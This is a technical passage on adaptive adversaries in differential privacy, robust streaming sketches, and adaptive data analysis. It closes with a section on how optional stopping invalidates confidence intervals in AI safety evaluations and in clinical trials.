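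In a space with many dimensions, this does little damage to an input fixed in advance. A vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.01 along a random direction, which a small amount of noise can hide. An adaptive adversary submits a vector of length 1 that points exactly along the first noise vector, with the opposite vector as the alternative. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction hardly ever hides which of the two was submitted. Denisov and colleagues prove that ε must then be at least 33, even with δ as large as 1/4. At ε = 33, the factor e^ε is about 2 · 10¹⁴, which offers no privacy in practice.

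### Why pure privacy carries over

Denisov and colleagues prove that every algorithm that satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0) for fixed streams also satisfies it for adaptive inputs, with the same ε. Both examples therefore need δ > 0.

Consider a deterministic adversary and a transcript a = (a₁, …, a_T) of the algorithm's outputs. The adversary's choices depend only on these outputs, so the transcript determines the stream g(a) that the algorithm receives if the side is left, and the stream h(a) if it is right. The algorithm produces each output from the records and outputs so far, and it makes no difference whether someone wrote those records down in advance. Therefore

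P(a | left) = P(M(g(a)) = a) and P(a | right) = P(M(h(a)) = a).

The adversary no longer appears on the right-hand sides. Pure privacy for the two fixed streams g(a) and h(a) gives P(a | left) ≤ e^ε · P(a | right), and summing over the transcripts in any set E gives the inequality for E. If the adversary tosses coins of its own, their probabilities are the same on both sides and cancel. As with the regret bounds for learners that draw fresh noise, the guarantee for fixed streams is a list of deterministic inequalities, here one for each transcript and pair of streams, and they all hold, so it doesn't matter which one the adversary chooses.

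When δ > 0, a single transcript a may violate the inequality P(M(g) = a) ≤ e^ε · P(M(h) = a). The transcript's excess is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right, or zero if the inequality holds. For any fixed pair of streams g and h, the excesses of all transcripts add up to at most δ. But an adaptive adversary's streams depend on the transcript, so its total adds excesses from different pairs of streams, and the bound for a fixed pair does not directly apply.

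The table gives the excess for the random-string algorithm with a two-bit string and two steps, for each value of r and each second record. The datasets on the two sides differ in one person's record.

| Second record | r = 00 | r = 01 | r = 10 | r = 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

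A fixed stream stays in one row, so its total is 1/4. The adaptive adversary sees r before picking the row, so its total is the sum of the diagonal, which is 1. With 40 bits there are 2⁴⁰ rows that each add up to 2⁻⁴⁰, and the diagonal still adds up to 1. In general, by the union bound, the adversary's total is at most δ times the number of stream pairs it can reach. Under pure privacy, every entry in the table is zero.

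### Sending the record to the copy that failed

An adversary can also build up δ across the parts of a system. Suppose several copies of a private algorithm each handle a separate part of the data, and one person's record goes to only one of them. If the algorithm publishes a single output, the person's privacy loss is that of one copy, however many copies there are. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) shows that this bound does not hold for approximate privacy if the adversary can add data over time.

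In the counterexample, each copy fails with probability δ₀ and, on its first input, outputs whether it has failed. A failed copy then outputs its second input unchanged. If someone decides in advance which copy will receive the sensitive record, the record leaks with probability δ₀. But an adversary can first send a harmless input to all ℓ copies, then send the sensitive record to one that has failed, if there is one. The record then leaks with probability 1 − (1 − δ₀)^ℓ, which is about 63 percent for δ₀ = 0.001 and 1,000 copies.

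Henzinger and colleagues also prove that the attack doesn't work if every copy has pure privacy. It also doesn't work, even with δ₀ > 0, if each copy receives its complete dataset before it publishes anything, because the sensitive record is then in place before the adversary can learn which copies have failed. If neither condition holds, the system needs a limit on the combined failure probability of all its copies, including those that never receive the sensitive record.

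### Private but wrong

Jain and colleagues asked whether some problem is much harder to solve privately for adaptive inputs than for fixed streams. The problems they studied didn't settle the question, because the lower bounds on error already hold for fixed streams and their algorithms nearly match those bounds for adaptive inputs. In 2026, Bun and colleagues showed that such a problem exists.

In their problem, d people first submit one secret bit each, written as +1 or −1, which together form a vector b. Then T further vectors v₁, v₂, … of the same kind arrive one at a time. After each arrival, the algorithm has to publish a vector y of d signs that resembles b slightly, and resembles the vectors seen so far only as much as b itself explains. Formally, if ⟨u, v⟩ is the number of positions where u and v agree minus the number where they differ, then

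|⟨y, v⟩ − α⟨b, v⟩| ≤ α²d/100

must hold for v = b and for every v that has arrived, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2.

For fixed streams, a survey technique called *randomized response* solves the problem. The algorithm keeps each person's bit with probability (1 + α)/2 and flips it otherwise, then publishes the resulting vector y at every step. For α = 1/15, it keeps a bit with probability 8/15 and flips it with probability 7/15. Their ratio is 8/7, so the algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy with ε of about 0.13.

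The algorithm draws y independently of the later vectors, so ⟨y, v⟩ is a sum of d independent terms with mean α⟨b, v⟩. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sum falls outside the allowed range with probability at most 2 · exp(−α⁴d/20,000) for each vector. The union bound multiplies this bound by T + 1, so the algorithm can stay accurate for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. With α = 1/15 and 100 billion bits, it can run for about 2 · 10²¹ steps.

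An adaptive adversary can make the mechanism fail in just two steps, by submitting the published y as the next vector. Since y agrees with itself in all d positions, and the problem allows a value of only about α²d, or d/225, repeating the same answer is now wrong. The accuracy guarantee holds for any list of vectors fixed in advance, but it cannot hold for all possible vectors at once, because y is one of them.

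The random-string algorithm loses privacy under adaptive inputs. Randomized response stays private because it satisfies pure differential privacy, but it loses accuracy. Privacy and accuracy therefore need separate checks, because a proof that an algorithm stays private when its users react does not show that its answers are still accurate.

A different algorithm could compute a new answer each time, but Bun and colleagues prove that no private algorithm can keep answering accurately. Suppose the adversary always submits the latest output as the next vector. Every accurate answer must agree with b slightly more often than chance, and with the earlier answers no more often than their shared agreement with b would produce. The answers therefore resemble nearly independent noisy copies of b, and a majority vote in each position removes most of the noise. After 1 + 100/α² answers, or 22,501 for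 α = 1/15, the vote agrees with b in at least 94 percent of positions.

To breach privacy, the adversary uses its one pair of alternative records for a randomly chosen person's bit. The algorithm can't tell which person that is, so the vote also recovers this bit more than 90 percent of the time. But if an algorithm is private with ε = 1/5 and δ = 1/20, the adversary can guess the bit correctly at most about 64 percent of the time. So no algorithm with that much privacy can stay accurate with probability 99/100 for this many steps. This limit on the number of steps doesn't grow with d, while the limit for fixed streams grows exponentially. With their current constants, however, these proofs establish a gap only above ten billion bits, so the theorem describes growth rates rather than any realistic database.

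### The least busy road

Bun and colleagues ask whether a more natural problem shows the same separation, and Li and colleagues published one that does a few months later. In their problem, each record adds between 0 and 1 to the running total of each of d roads. After every record, the algorithm must name a road whose total exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed percentage plus an additive error. The question is how large the additive error has to be.

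For fixed streams, Li and colleagues give an algorithm that names the same road until a private test shows that its total is too high, then draws a new one at random, favoring low totals. Each new draw uses up some privacy, so draws must be rare. Because the stream is fixed before any road is drawn, it can't be designed to target the named road. Forcing a new draw requires raising the totals of many roads, which soon raises the smallest total too. The additive error therefore grows only like a power of the logarithms of d and T.

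An adaptive adversary adds traffic to whichever road the algorithm has just named. It can start with totals that encode private bits, using two roads for each bit and leaving one of them empty. Each time the algorithm names an empty road, it reveals a bit, and the adversary then fills that road until the algorithm has to name another. To protect the bits, the algorithm must tolerate an error that, on long enough streams, is at least about √d/ε for approximate privacy and d/ε for pure privacy, up to logarithmic factors. Allowing a percentage error no longer helps, because the smallest total is zero throughout.

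The separation disappears if the task is instead to name the busiest road, because adding traffic to the named road only makes it a better answer. The algorithm needs a new draw only after the largest total has grown by roughly the allowed percentage. With an allowance of 10 percent and a million records, this can happen at most about 145 times, regardless of what the adversary sees.

### Adaptive composition

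An analyst usually runs many private algorithms on the same data and chooses each one after seeing the results of the last. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan modeled this in 2010 as a game in which an adversary picks a new private algorithm and a new pair of neighboring datasets in every round. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state two bounds for k rounds of (ε, δ)-private algorithms:

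- Basic composition: the whole interaction is (kε, kδ)-private.
- Advanced composition: for any δ̂ > 0, it is (ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̂)), kδ + δ̂)-private.

For 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, basic composition gives a total ε of 100, which is useless, while advanced composition gives about 6.3 with δ̂ = 10⁻⁶. The privacy loss in a round is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probabilities under the two datasets. Advanced composition gives a smaller total because this loss is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the fluctuations partly cancel over many rounds. High-probability regret bounds for learners rely on the same cancellation.

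Both bounds hold against an adaptive analyst because each algorithm uses fresh randomness, so its guarantee holds given every history. The random-string algorithm doesn't fit this pattern, since its later steps reuse a string that it has already published. (Other algorithms use differential privacy to hide their own random draws from the people who query them.)

Rogers and colleagues point out an often overlooked condition: the analyst may choose the algorithms along the way, but must fix their privacy parameters and the number of rounds in advance. Suppose an analyst keeps asking questions until an answer exceeds some threshold and then stops after k rounds. Putting this k into the formula for advanced composition may give a false result, because the formula holds for each k fixed in advance, while an analyst who watches the outputs can stop when the privacy loss happens to be high. To cover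 any such stopping rule, the bound would have to hold with high probability for all k at once.

Basic composition remains valid, so the parameters used so far can still be added up. To get the better rate, Rogers and colleagues introduce two tools. A *privacy filter* takes a budget set in advance and halts the analysis before the loss exceeds it. A *privacy odometer* has no budget and reports a running bound on the loss that holds in all rounds at once with high probability. The odometer is harder to build because its bound must be tight in every round, while a filter only compares the loss with a fixed budget. Rogers and colleagues prove that in some cases an odometer can't match the filter's rate, but their odometer is worse than advanced composition by at most a factor of about √(log log n) for n records.

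Their filter had large constants. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, construct one that matches advanced composition, constants included. For algorithms with pure privacy and parameters ε₁, ε₂, …, the analyst must stop before

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε_m²) + ½ Σε_m²

exceeds the budget ε. Each ε_m may depend on all earlier outputs, as long as the m-th algorithm meets its guarantee given those outputs. With a budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the sum of squares can reach about 0.035. This allows 349 queries at ε_m = 0.01, compared with 100 under basic composition. An analyst who notices something interesting after 100 of these queries can instead spend the rest on nine more precise ones at ε_m = 0.05. The number of rounds no longer matters, only the sum of squares.

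### Private gradient descent

Inputs can depend on earlier outputs even when there is no adversary. *Gradient descent* trains a model by repeatedly computing a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases its error fastest, and moving the parameters the other way. In the private version, the algorithm shortens any gradient that exceeds a length limit and adds noise before it updates the parameters. Even if the training examples are fixed from the start, the algorithm computes each gradient at the current parameters, which contain all the earlier noise. Denisov and colleagues explain that the stream of gradients is therefore adaptive, so a privacy proof for fixed streams isn't enough.

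Adaptive composition covers this case when each step adds fresh noise, but that noise accumulates. At a constant learning rate, the parameters after t steps are a multiple of the sum of the first t gradients, and a sum of 1,023 separately noised gradients contains 1,023 noise terms. The *binary tree mechanism* instead adds noise to the totals of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more gradients, then adds these noisy totals to obtain each sum. For example, the first 600 gradients consist of blocks of 512, 64, 16 and 8, so their sum contains four noise terms. A sum of up to 1,023 gradients needs at most ten. Each gradient now affects several blocks, so each noise term must be larger, but over many steps the total error is still much smaller.

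The noise on the first block of 512 is part of every sum from the 512th to the 1,023rd, so it is persistent randomness. Denisov and colleagues prove that this persistence is harmless when the noise is Gaussian. Their theorem covers any method that, like the tree, adds independent Gaussian noise to fixed linear combinations of the inputs and calculates the outputs from the results. If such a method is (ε, δ)-private for fixed streams, it is also private for adaptive ones, with the same ε and δ.

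The proof uses the fact that independent Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation. A suitable rotation turns the method into an equivalent one that draws new, independent noise in each step and then processes only what it has already released. The original method therefore only appears to carry noise from one step to the next, and the bound for each step holds given every history. In Denisov and colleagues' two-vector counterexample, the first draw determines the direction in which the second noise vector is small, so no single rotation can separate the two draws.

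Denisov and colleagues then searched for the combinations with the least error and used them to train language models on data from many users. Among private methods that pass over the data once, theirs closed two-thirds of the performance gap between the previous best and non-private training. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to training that passes over the same data several times. The theorem requires the learning rates to be fixed in advance. Methods such as AdaGrad set them according to the gradients seen so far, which makes the combinations adaptive, and Denisov and colleagues leave open whether their approach can cover that case.

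## Random samples and sketches that answer many queries

The binary tree mechanism can safely reuse Gaussian noise, but most algorithms that reuse randomness lack this protection. Two common examples are the *sketch*, a small random summary of a long data stream, and the random sample a statistician uses to answer questions about a population. Both can answer an enormous number of questions fixed in advance but can fail after a modest number of questions that depend on earlier answers.

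### The sign sketch

Suppose a network operator wants to know how unevenly traffic is spread over n addresses. Let x_i be the number of packets for address i. A useful measure is the squared length ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x_n², which is larger when a few addresses receive most of the packets. Storing all n counts may take too much memory, but a sketch by Alon, Matias and Szegedy needs only one counter. At the start, the algorithm draws a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1, for each address. It can generate the signs from a short random seed instead of storing them. Whenever x_i changes by Δ, the algorithm adds Δ · s_i to the counter, so the counter always equals ⟨s, x⟩ = s₁x₁ + … + s_nx_n. It squares the counter to estimate ‖x‖².

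For every fixed x, the estimate is correct on average:

E[⟨s, x⟩²] = Σ_i x_i² + Σ_{i≠j} x_i x_j · E[s_i s_j] = ‖x‖².

The last step holds because the product of two independent signs has mean zero. A single counter gives a noisy estimate. If four addresses have received one packet each, the estimate is 16 with probability 1/8, 4 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8. Its mean is 4, the true value. To bring the relative error down to about ε, the algorithm averages the estimates from about 1/ε² counters with independent signs.

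This calculation requires x to be independent of s. Suppose there is one counter, and an adversary that sees the estimates can insert and delete packets. It sends a packet to address 1, then sends one to each of the other addresses in turn. It keeps each new packet that raises the estimate and deletes each one that lowers it.

| Packet to address | Hidden sign | Counter | Estimate | Adversary's response | True ‖x‖² afterwards |
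|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 1 | 1 | keep | 1 |
| 2 | − | 0 | 0 | delete | 1 |
| 3 | + | 2 | 4 | keep | 2 |
| 4 | + | 3 | 9 | keep | 3 |
| 5 | − | 2 | 4 | delete | 3 |
| 6 | + | 4 | 16 | keep | 4 |

The estimate is now four times too high. After 100 addresses, the adversary will have kept about 50 packets, and the estimate will be about 2,500 instead of 50. The signs are persistent randomness, and each estimate reveals whether one more address has the same sign as address 1.

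Using more counters only delays the failure. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes an attack from *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020) that works against t counters and needs no deletions. After a burst of packets to one address, the adversary sends a single packet to each new address. This adds 1 to ‖x‖² and 1 + 2c to the estimate, where c measures how well the new address's signs match the current counters. If the estimate rises by less than 1, c must be negative, and the adversary sends a second packet to that address. The addresses that increase the estimate by too little therefore receive twice as much traffic. After a number of updates proportional to t, the estimate is less than half the true value with probability at least 9/10.

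Woodruff and Zhou also consider sketches with r rows that estimate ‖x‖² by the squared length of the sketch. An attacker can make such a sketch fail with only two adaptive queries, after a number of queries proportional to r that are all chosen without looking at any answer.

### An analyst who combines lucky questions

A random sample has the same weakness. A *statistical query* asks what fraction of a large population has some property, and an answer is accurate if its error is at most α. A statistician who draws n people at random can answer with the fraction in the sample. For k queries fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that the probability of at least one inaccurate answer is at most 2k · e^(−2nα²). With α = 0.05, a sample of 2,902 people can answer 10,000 such queries with at most a 1 percent chance that any answer is inaccurate.

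Woodruff and Zhou describe how an analyst can make such averages fail by combining the queries that happened to look good. Suppose the sample has 1,000 people, and the analyst asks 1,001 unrelated yes-or-no questions to which exactly half the population would answer yes. The sample averages typically differ from 50 percent by a percentage point or two. For each question, the analyst labels the more common answer in the sample "lucky". The analyst then asks what fraction of people give the lucky answer to most of the questions.

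The fraction is one half in the population but about 79 percent in the sample. Each sampled person helped determine which answers were lucky, and so gives the lucky answer about 51.3 percent of the time. This small edge adds up over 1,001 questions. Even 25 questions would produce an error of about 0.05. To keep the error from this attack below 0.05 after 10,000 questions, the statistician would need a sample of about 400,000 people.

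An adversary who also supplies the data can make a sample completely unrepresentative. Suppose a streaming algorithm keeps each incoming number with a fixed probability, and the adversary sees which ones it keeps. The adversary first submits 0.5. Whenever the algorithm keeps a number, the adversary submits only larger numbers from then on, and whenever the algorithm discards one, only smaller numbers. The adversary always picks the midpoint of the remaining range, as in the vault game. The sample always consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. The attack needs very precise numbers, with one more binary digit in each round.

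### How many samples k queries need

The table lists several ways to answer k adaptive queries with error α. It omits constants and logarithms, which can matter. For example, the first row gives 400, whereas the calculation above gave 2,902.

| Method | Samples needed | For k = 10,000 and α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages, queries fixed in advance | 1/α² | 400 |
| A fresh sample for each query | k/α² | 4,000,000 |
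| One sample with privacy noise | √k/α² | 40,000 |
| Mechanism of November 2026 | √k/α + 1/α² | 2,400 |

A fresh sample for each query is fresh randomness, so the usual bound holds given every history, but the cost is proportional to k.

The third method, by Dwork and colleagues, adds noise to each average so that the answers satisfy differential privacy with respect to the people in the sample. Since the answers hardly depend on any one person, the analyst's later queries can't depend much on who is in the sample. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, explain the number of samples needed. To keep the sample averages within about α of the truth, the total privacy parameter ε must be about α. Answering k queries at that privacy level requires noise of size √k/(nε). Setting this equal to α gives n = √k/α².

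Their own mechanism, the last in the table, allows ε to be roughly constant. The noise then requires only √k/α samples, but the sample averages may be too far off. The mechanism corrects them as follows:

1. Weaker privacy still ensures that some slight reweighting of the sampled people would make the weighted averages accurate for all k queries. The mechanism doesn't know these weights, so it starts with equal ones.
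2. It compares each answer with the answer from a second, independent group of people.
3. If the two differ noticeably, it shifts the weights. When the first group's answer was too low, for example, people with the property gain weight.
4. Each correction brings the weights closer to the right ones by at least a minimum amount. The number of corrections is therefore at most about 1/α², or 400 in the example, however many queries the analyst asks.

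The second group also needs protection, since each correction reveals something about it. With only one such group, the mechanism would need about 1/α³ samples, or 8,000. It instead uses a chain of groups, each checking the one before. Each group has half the privacy parameter and a quarter of the correction limit of the previous group, so it needs only about 1/α² samples. The number of groups grows like log(1/α). Gribelyuk and colleagues verified their results with the proof checker Lean.

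No mechanism can do much better in general. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm with n samples can accurately answer about n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered that number of queries to a constant times n², which matches the privacy method up to logarithms when α is constant. Both results assume that one-way functions exist, as most cryptography does. If each record has on the order of n² yes-or-no attributes, Steinke and Ullman's result holds without this assumption, even for algorithms with unlimited computing time. By contrast, the number of queries that can be answered accurately grows exponentially with n when the queries are fixed in advance. The two papers' results imply that a mechanism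 needs at least about √k/α + 1/α² samples when the records have enough attributes, so the 2026 mechanism is optimal up to logarithms.

The proofs describe an analyst who uses the answers to find out who is in the sample. They rely on *fingerprinting codes*, which were invented to catch film pirates. A company gives each customer a copy with a different pattern of watermarks. Pirates can mix their copies, but any mark that all their copies share also appears in the pirated copy. With enough marks, the company can identify at least one pirate. In the proofs, the sampled people are the pirates, each query is a watermark, and the answers are the pirated copy.

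Hardt and Ullman's analyst identifies one sampled person with about n² queries, leaves that person out of later queries and starts again, which takes about n³ queries in total. Steinke and Ullman reduce the total to about n² by using an interactive code, in which the company cuts off each pirate as soon as it identifies one. Once only a few people in the sample remain unidentified, the analyst can easily find a query that gets a badly wrong answer. Encryption, which requires the one-way functions, hides how each query applies to people outside the sample.

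When records have few attributes, a mechanism that knows the set U of possible records can avoid this limit. About √(log |U|)/α² samples are then enough, and the number of queries affects this bound only through logarithms. However, the running time of such methods grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

### Repairs for answers that seldom change

For streams, the most efficient repairs use the fact that some answers can't change often. In a stream of a million packets with no deletions, ‖x‖² never falls and is at most 10¹², so it can grow by 10 percent only about 290 times. The largest possible number of such changes is called the *flip number*, written λ. If the algorithm publishes a new figure only when the old one is too far off, the adversary sees about 290 figures instead of a million.

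*Sketch switching*, from *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, works like this:

1. The algorithm starts about λ independent sketches and feeds every update to all of them.
2. It keeps publishing the same figure as long as the active sketch roughly agrees with it.
3. When they no longer agree, it publishes the active sketch's estimate, retires that sketch and activates the next one.

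Suppose the adversary is deterministic. While the published figure stays the same, the adversary learns only that it hasn't changed, so it makes the updates it would have listed in advance for the case in which the figure never changes again. This list may depend on retired sketches but not on the active one, so the active sketch's fixed-sequence guarantee applies until the next change.

Another repair from the same paper uses a single sketch and a union bound over the possible histories of published figures. A deterministic adversary's updates depend only on this history, so there are at most as many possible streams as histories. If the figure changes 290 times in a million steps and takes one of 300 values each time, there are about 2^6,200 histories. A union bound over every way to send a million packets to a million addresses would have to cover about 2^20,000,000 streams. The sketch's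 failure probability for each fixed stream must be smaller by a factor of about 2^6,200, but its memory grows only with the logarithm of that factor. The bound for an agent that learns only s bits likewise counts what the agent could observe instead of every possible action sequence.

A third approach uses differential privacy to hide the algorithm's own random draws. The "people" whose privacy it protects are the random seeds of several copies of the sketch:

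1. All copies process the whole stream.
2. After each update, the algorithm counts how many copies disagree with the published figure. It adds noise to the count and compares it with a noisy threshold.
3. If the noisy count reaches the threshold, it publishes a differentially private median of the copies' estimates.

No single seed has much influence on the published figures, so the adversary can't tailor its updates to the seeds. The proof reuses the theorem about samples, with the seeds as a random sample of all possible seeds. The query is the fraction of seeds that would give an accurate estimate for the current stream. Privacy ensures that this fraction is nearly the same among the copies as among all seeds, so most copies stay accurate. By advanced composition, the number of copies needed grows only like √λ, which is about 17 for λ = 290, before constants and logarithms.

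To estimate ‖x‖² to within a fraction ε, sketch switching needs memory of about 1/ε³ and the privacy method about 1/ε^2.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. A later method by Woodruff and Zhou needs only about 1/ε², as for fixed streams. It uses small, rough sketches for most of the changes, because small increases don't need precise estimates. For example, if an accurate sketch gives 1,000 for ‖x‖² and the true value then rises to about 1,100, an estimate of the increase that is off by 10 causes an overall error of less than 1 percent.

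### An exponential gap

Some streaming problems require far more memory when the stream can adapt to the algorithm's answers. *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (2021), by Kaplan and colleagues, converts the lower bound for samples into one for streams. In their problem, the first n items of the stream are data records. Later updates encode yes-or-no questions, and the algorithm must give the fraction of records for which the answer is yes. If the stream is fixed in advance, a small random sample of the records is enough. For any number w, Woodruff and Zhou give a version that requires on the order of log² w bits of memory for fixed streams but at least w bits against an adaptive adversary.

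To see why, suppose an algorithm with less memory could withstand an adaptive adversary. Once it has read the records, they can affect its answers only through its w bits of memory, so for any fixed values of the other random draws, there are at most 2^w possible histories. If the number of records, n, is several times w, a union bound over these histories shows that the answer to every question is about the same on the records as on the whole population. The algorithm could then answer more than n² adaptive queries from n samples, which Steinke and Ullman ruled out. The full proof must also hide how each question applies to people who are not among the records. It uses encryption that needs no unproven assumption, because the encryption only has to withstand an algorithm with limited memory.

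The streams in this proof have on the order of w⁵ updates. If w is a million bits, log² w is about 400, but the stream has about 10³⁰ updates. The theorem rules out a general method that makes every streaming algorithm robust with little overhead, but it doesn't show that the gap is this large for realistic data streams.

### Deletions and new random bits

If the stream includes deletions, the flip number can be as large as the number of updates. An adversary that repeatedly inserts and deletes one packet makes ‖x‖² alternate between 0 and 1. Over a million updates, sketch switching would need about a million sketches, and the privacy method would need about a thousand.

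Until 2026, all known low-memory algorithms for long streams with deletions were *linear sketches*, which store the product Ax for a random matrix A with far fewer rows than x has entries. The sign sketch is one example. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, explain why such sketches fail. The algorithm draws all its random bits at the start and is deterministic afterwards, so an adversary can gradually work out the bits and then construct an input that makes the estimate wrong. According to earlier results they cite, a linear sketch that withstands this attack and estimates ‖x‖² to within any constant factor needs a number of rows proportional to n, which takes about as much memory as storing x itself. Researchers had conjectured that every robust algorithm needs this much memory, but Gribelyuk and colleagues disproved this with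 an algorithm that draws new random bits as it runs.

Suppose the algorithm starts a new sketch B partway through the stream. Let z be the traffic up to that point and q the traffic since, so x = z + q. An older sketch A has seen everything, while B has seen only q. Since

‖x‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖q‖² + 2⟨z, q⟩,

the algorithm can add A's estimate of ‖z‖² to B's estimate of ‖q‖². The sum is accurate if z and q are nearly perpendicular. If it is not, q must point partly along z or partly against it, and the algorithm can use this to learn about z.

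For example, let z = (3, 4) and q = (−3, 0), as happens when someone deletes all the packets for the first address. The sum is 25 + 9 = 34, but the true value is 16. The algorithm keeps a guess v for z, which starts at zero, and estimates ‖x‖² by ‖z − v‖² + ‖v + q‖². The old sketch A detects that 34 is too high, so the algorithm moves v in the direction opposite to q. If it moves to v = (3, 0), the estimate becomes 16 + 0, which is correct. (The real algorithm takes smaller steps, because it knows the lengths only approximately.)

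Each correction reduces the guess's squared error by a fraction of about ε², so A needs only about (log n)/ε² corrections, however long the stream is. Estimating ‖v + q‖² is a smaller problem of the same kind, which the algorithm solves the same way over shorter and shorter intervals. The persistent randomness in each sketch therefore has to withstand only a limited number of adaptive corrections.

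The first version of this algorithm needed memory of about 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. In November 2026, Gribelyuk and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε², from 160,000 to 400 for ε = 0.05. One improvement is that the algorithm keeps the information from shorter intervals when it corrects the guess for a longer one. The other is that it uses the mechanism for statistical queries in the last row of the table above. Each row of random signs corresponds to a sampled person, and the vector whose length the algorithm needs corresponds to the query. Since 1/ε² is also optimal for fixed streams, robustness now multiplies the memory by at most a power of log n. This may still be substantial in practice, because with a million addresses, each power contributes a factor of about 20.

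### Adversaries with little memory

An adversary that remembers every figure and every update may be too strong to be realistic. In *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries*, Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal (2025) point out that the usual model gives the adversary far more memory than the algorithm. They consider a *memoryless* adversary, which sees only the latest published figure and doesn't know how many updates it has made. It may toss new coins in each round but can't remember the results.

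If such an adversary uses no randomness, it always responds to the same figure with the same update. In the earlier example, the figure for ‖x‖² takes only about 290 values when rounded to steps of 10 percent. The adversary can therefore use at most about 290 addresses, and the algorithm can simply count the packets for each one.

If the adversary tosses coins, its responses to any given figure are independent draws from one distribution, so it could make these draws in advance and write a separate list of updates for each figure. The sequence of updates is still not fixed, because the algorithm's random draws affect how quickly the adversary works through each list. But if the order of the updates doesn't matter to the sketch, only the number of entries used from each list matters. With 290 lists and a million updates, there are about 2^5,800 combinations, and a union bound over them increases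 the memory needed by a factor of a few hundred, ignoring logarithmic factors. An adversary that can also remember k bits behaves as though it had 2^k times as many lists, so the algorithm needs up to 2^k times as much memory.

Even memoryless adversaries can defeat most of the older repairs. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that such adversaries can produce streams in which ‖x‖² changes often while many addresses have nonzero counts. In a million updates, the number of changes and the number of these addresses can both be on the order of a thousand. When the paper appeared, the best robust algorithm for ‖x‖² with deletions needed memory that grew like m^0.4 for m updates, and assuming a weaker adversary seemed a promising way to avoid this. The 2026 algorithms need much less memory against fully adaptive adversaries. The low-memory approach is still simpler, and it applies to any function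 of the counts that has an order-independent sketch.

But the restriction rules out ordinary behavior. To carry out the attack in the first table, an adversary must at least remember which address it is testing. This takes 7 bits for 100 addresses, which raises the bound on the algorithm's memory by a factor of at least 128. For a million addresses it takes 20 bits, and the factor is at least about a million. An analyst who takes notes, or a program that keeps a log, has far more than 20 bits of memory.

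## Safety evaluations fixed in advance

A tester with only one question can get misleading results by choosing when to stop, just as an analyst who puts many questions to one sample can by choosing each question after seeing earlier answers. Suppose a company runs an AI model on a series of test cases, counts the unsafe responses and reports a 95 percent confidence interval for the model's *failure rate*, the share of all such cases in which it responds unsafely. The 95 percent confidence level applies when the number of cases is fixed in advance. In practice, testers often watch the results come in and keep running cases until they like what they see.

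### Stopping when the numbers look good

Fixing the number of cases n in advance fixes the action sequence: "continue" n − 1 times, then "stop". A stopping rule that depends on the results is a policy. The event bad(n) occurs when the interval computed after n cases misses the true failure rate. The usual 95% interval has only a fixed-sequence guarantee, that P(bad(n)) ≤ 0.05 for each n.

A policy guarantee is much stronger, and here it is equivalent to the simultaneous guarantee. The tester sees each result before deciding whether to stop, so one policy is to stop as soon as the interval misses the true rate. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't follow this rule on purpose, but can easily follow it by accident, for example by testing until the interval excludes 10 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

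Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often this goes wrong in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). Suppose an experimenter compares two equally good treatments and repeats a test at the 5 percent level at regular intervals. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, their chance of at least one false positive is 14.2 percent after five looks, 37.4 percent after 100 and 53.0 percent after 1,000. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives a longer list for normally distributed measurements:

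| Looks at the data | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The union bound for five looks is 25 percent. The true chance of a false positive is lower because each look includes all the earlier data. A result changes much only when the new data make up a fair share of the total, so the experimenter gets a nearly fresh chance of a false positive each time the data double. The overall chance therefore grows slowly, but it keeps growing if there is no limit on the data.

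*Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) simulates pass/fail results checked after every case, with a true pass rate of one half. The false-positive rates are somewhat lower, about 23 percent by 100 cases and 26 percent by 150. The first five results can never be significant, because five identical results occur by chance 6.25 percent of the time.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look. Five looks at the 1.58 percent level, or ten at 1.06 percent, have an overall error rate of 5 percent. The union bound would require levels of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, respectively. The experimenter must fix the number of looks in advance. Later methods let the schedule change during the study, but *Sequential Analysis* warns that the decision to take a look must not depend on the results.

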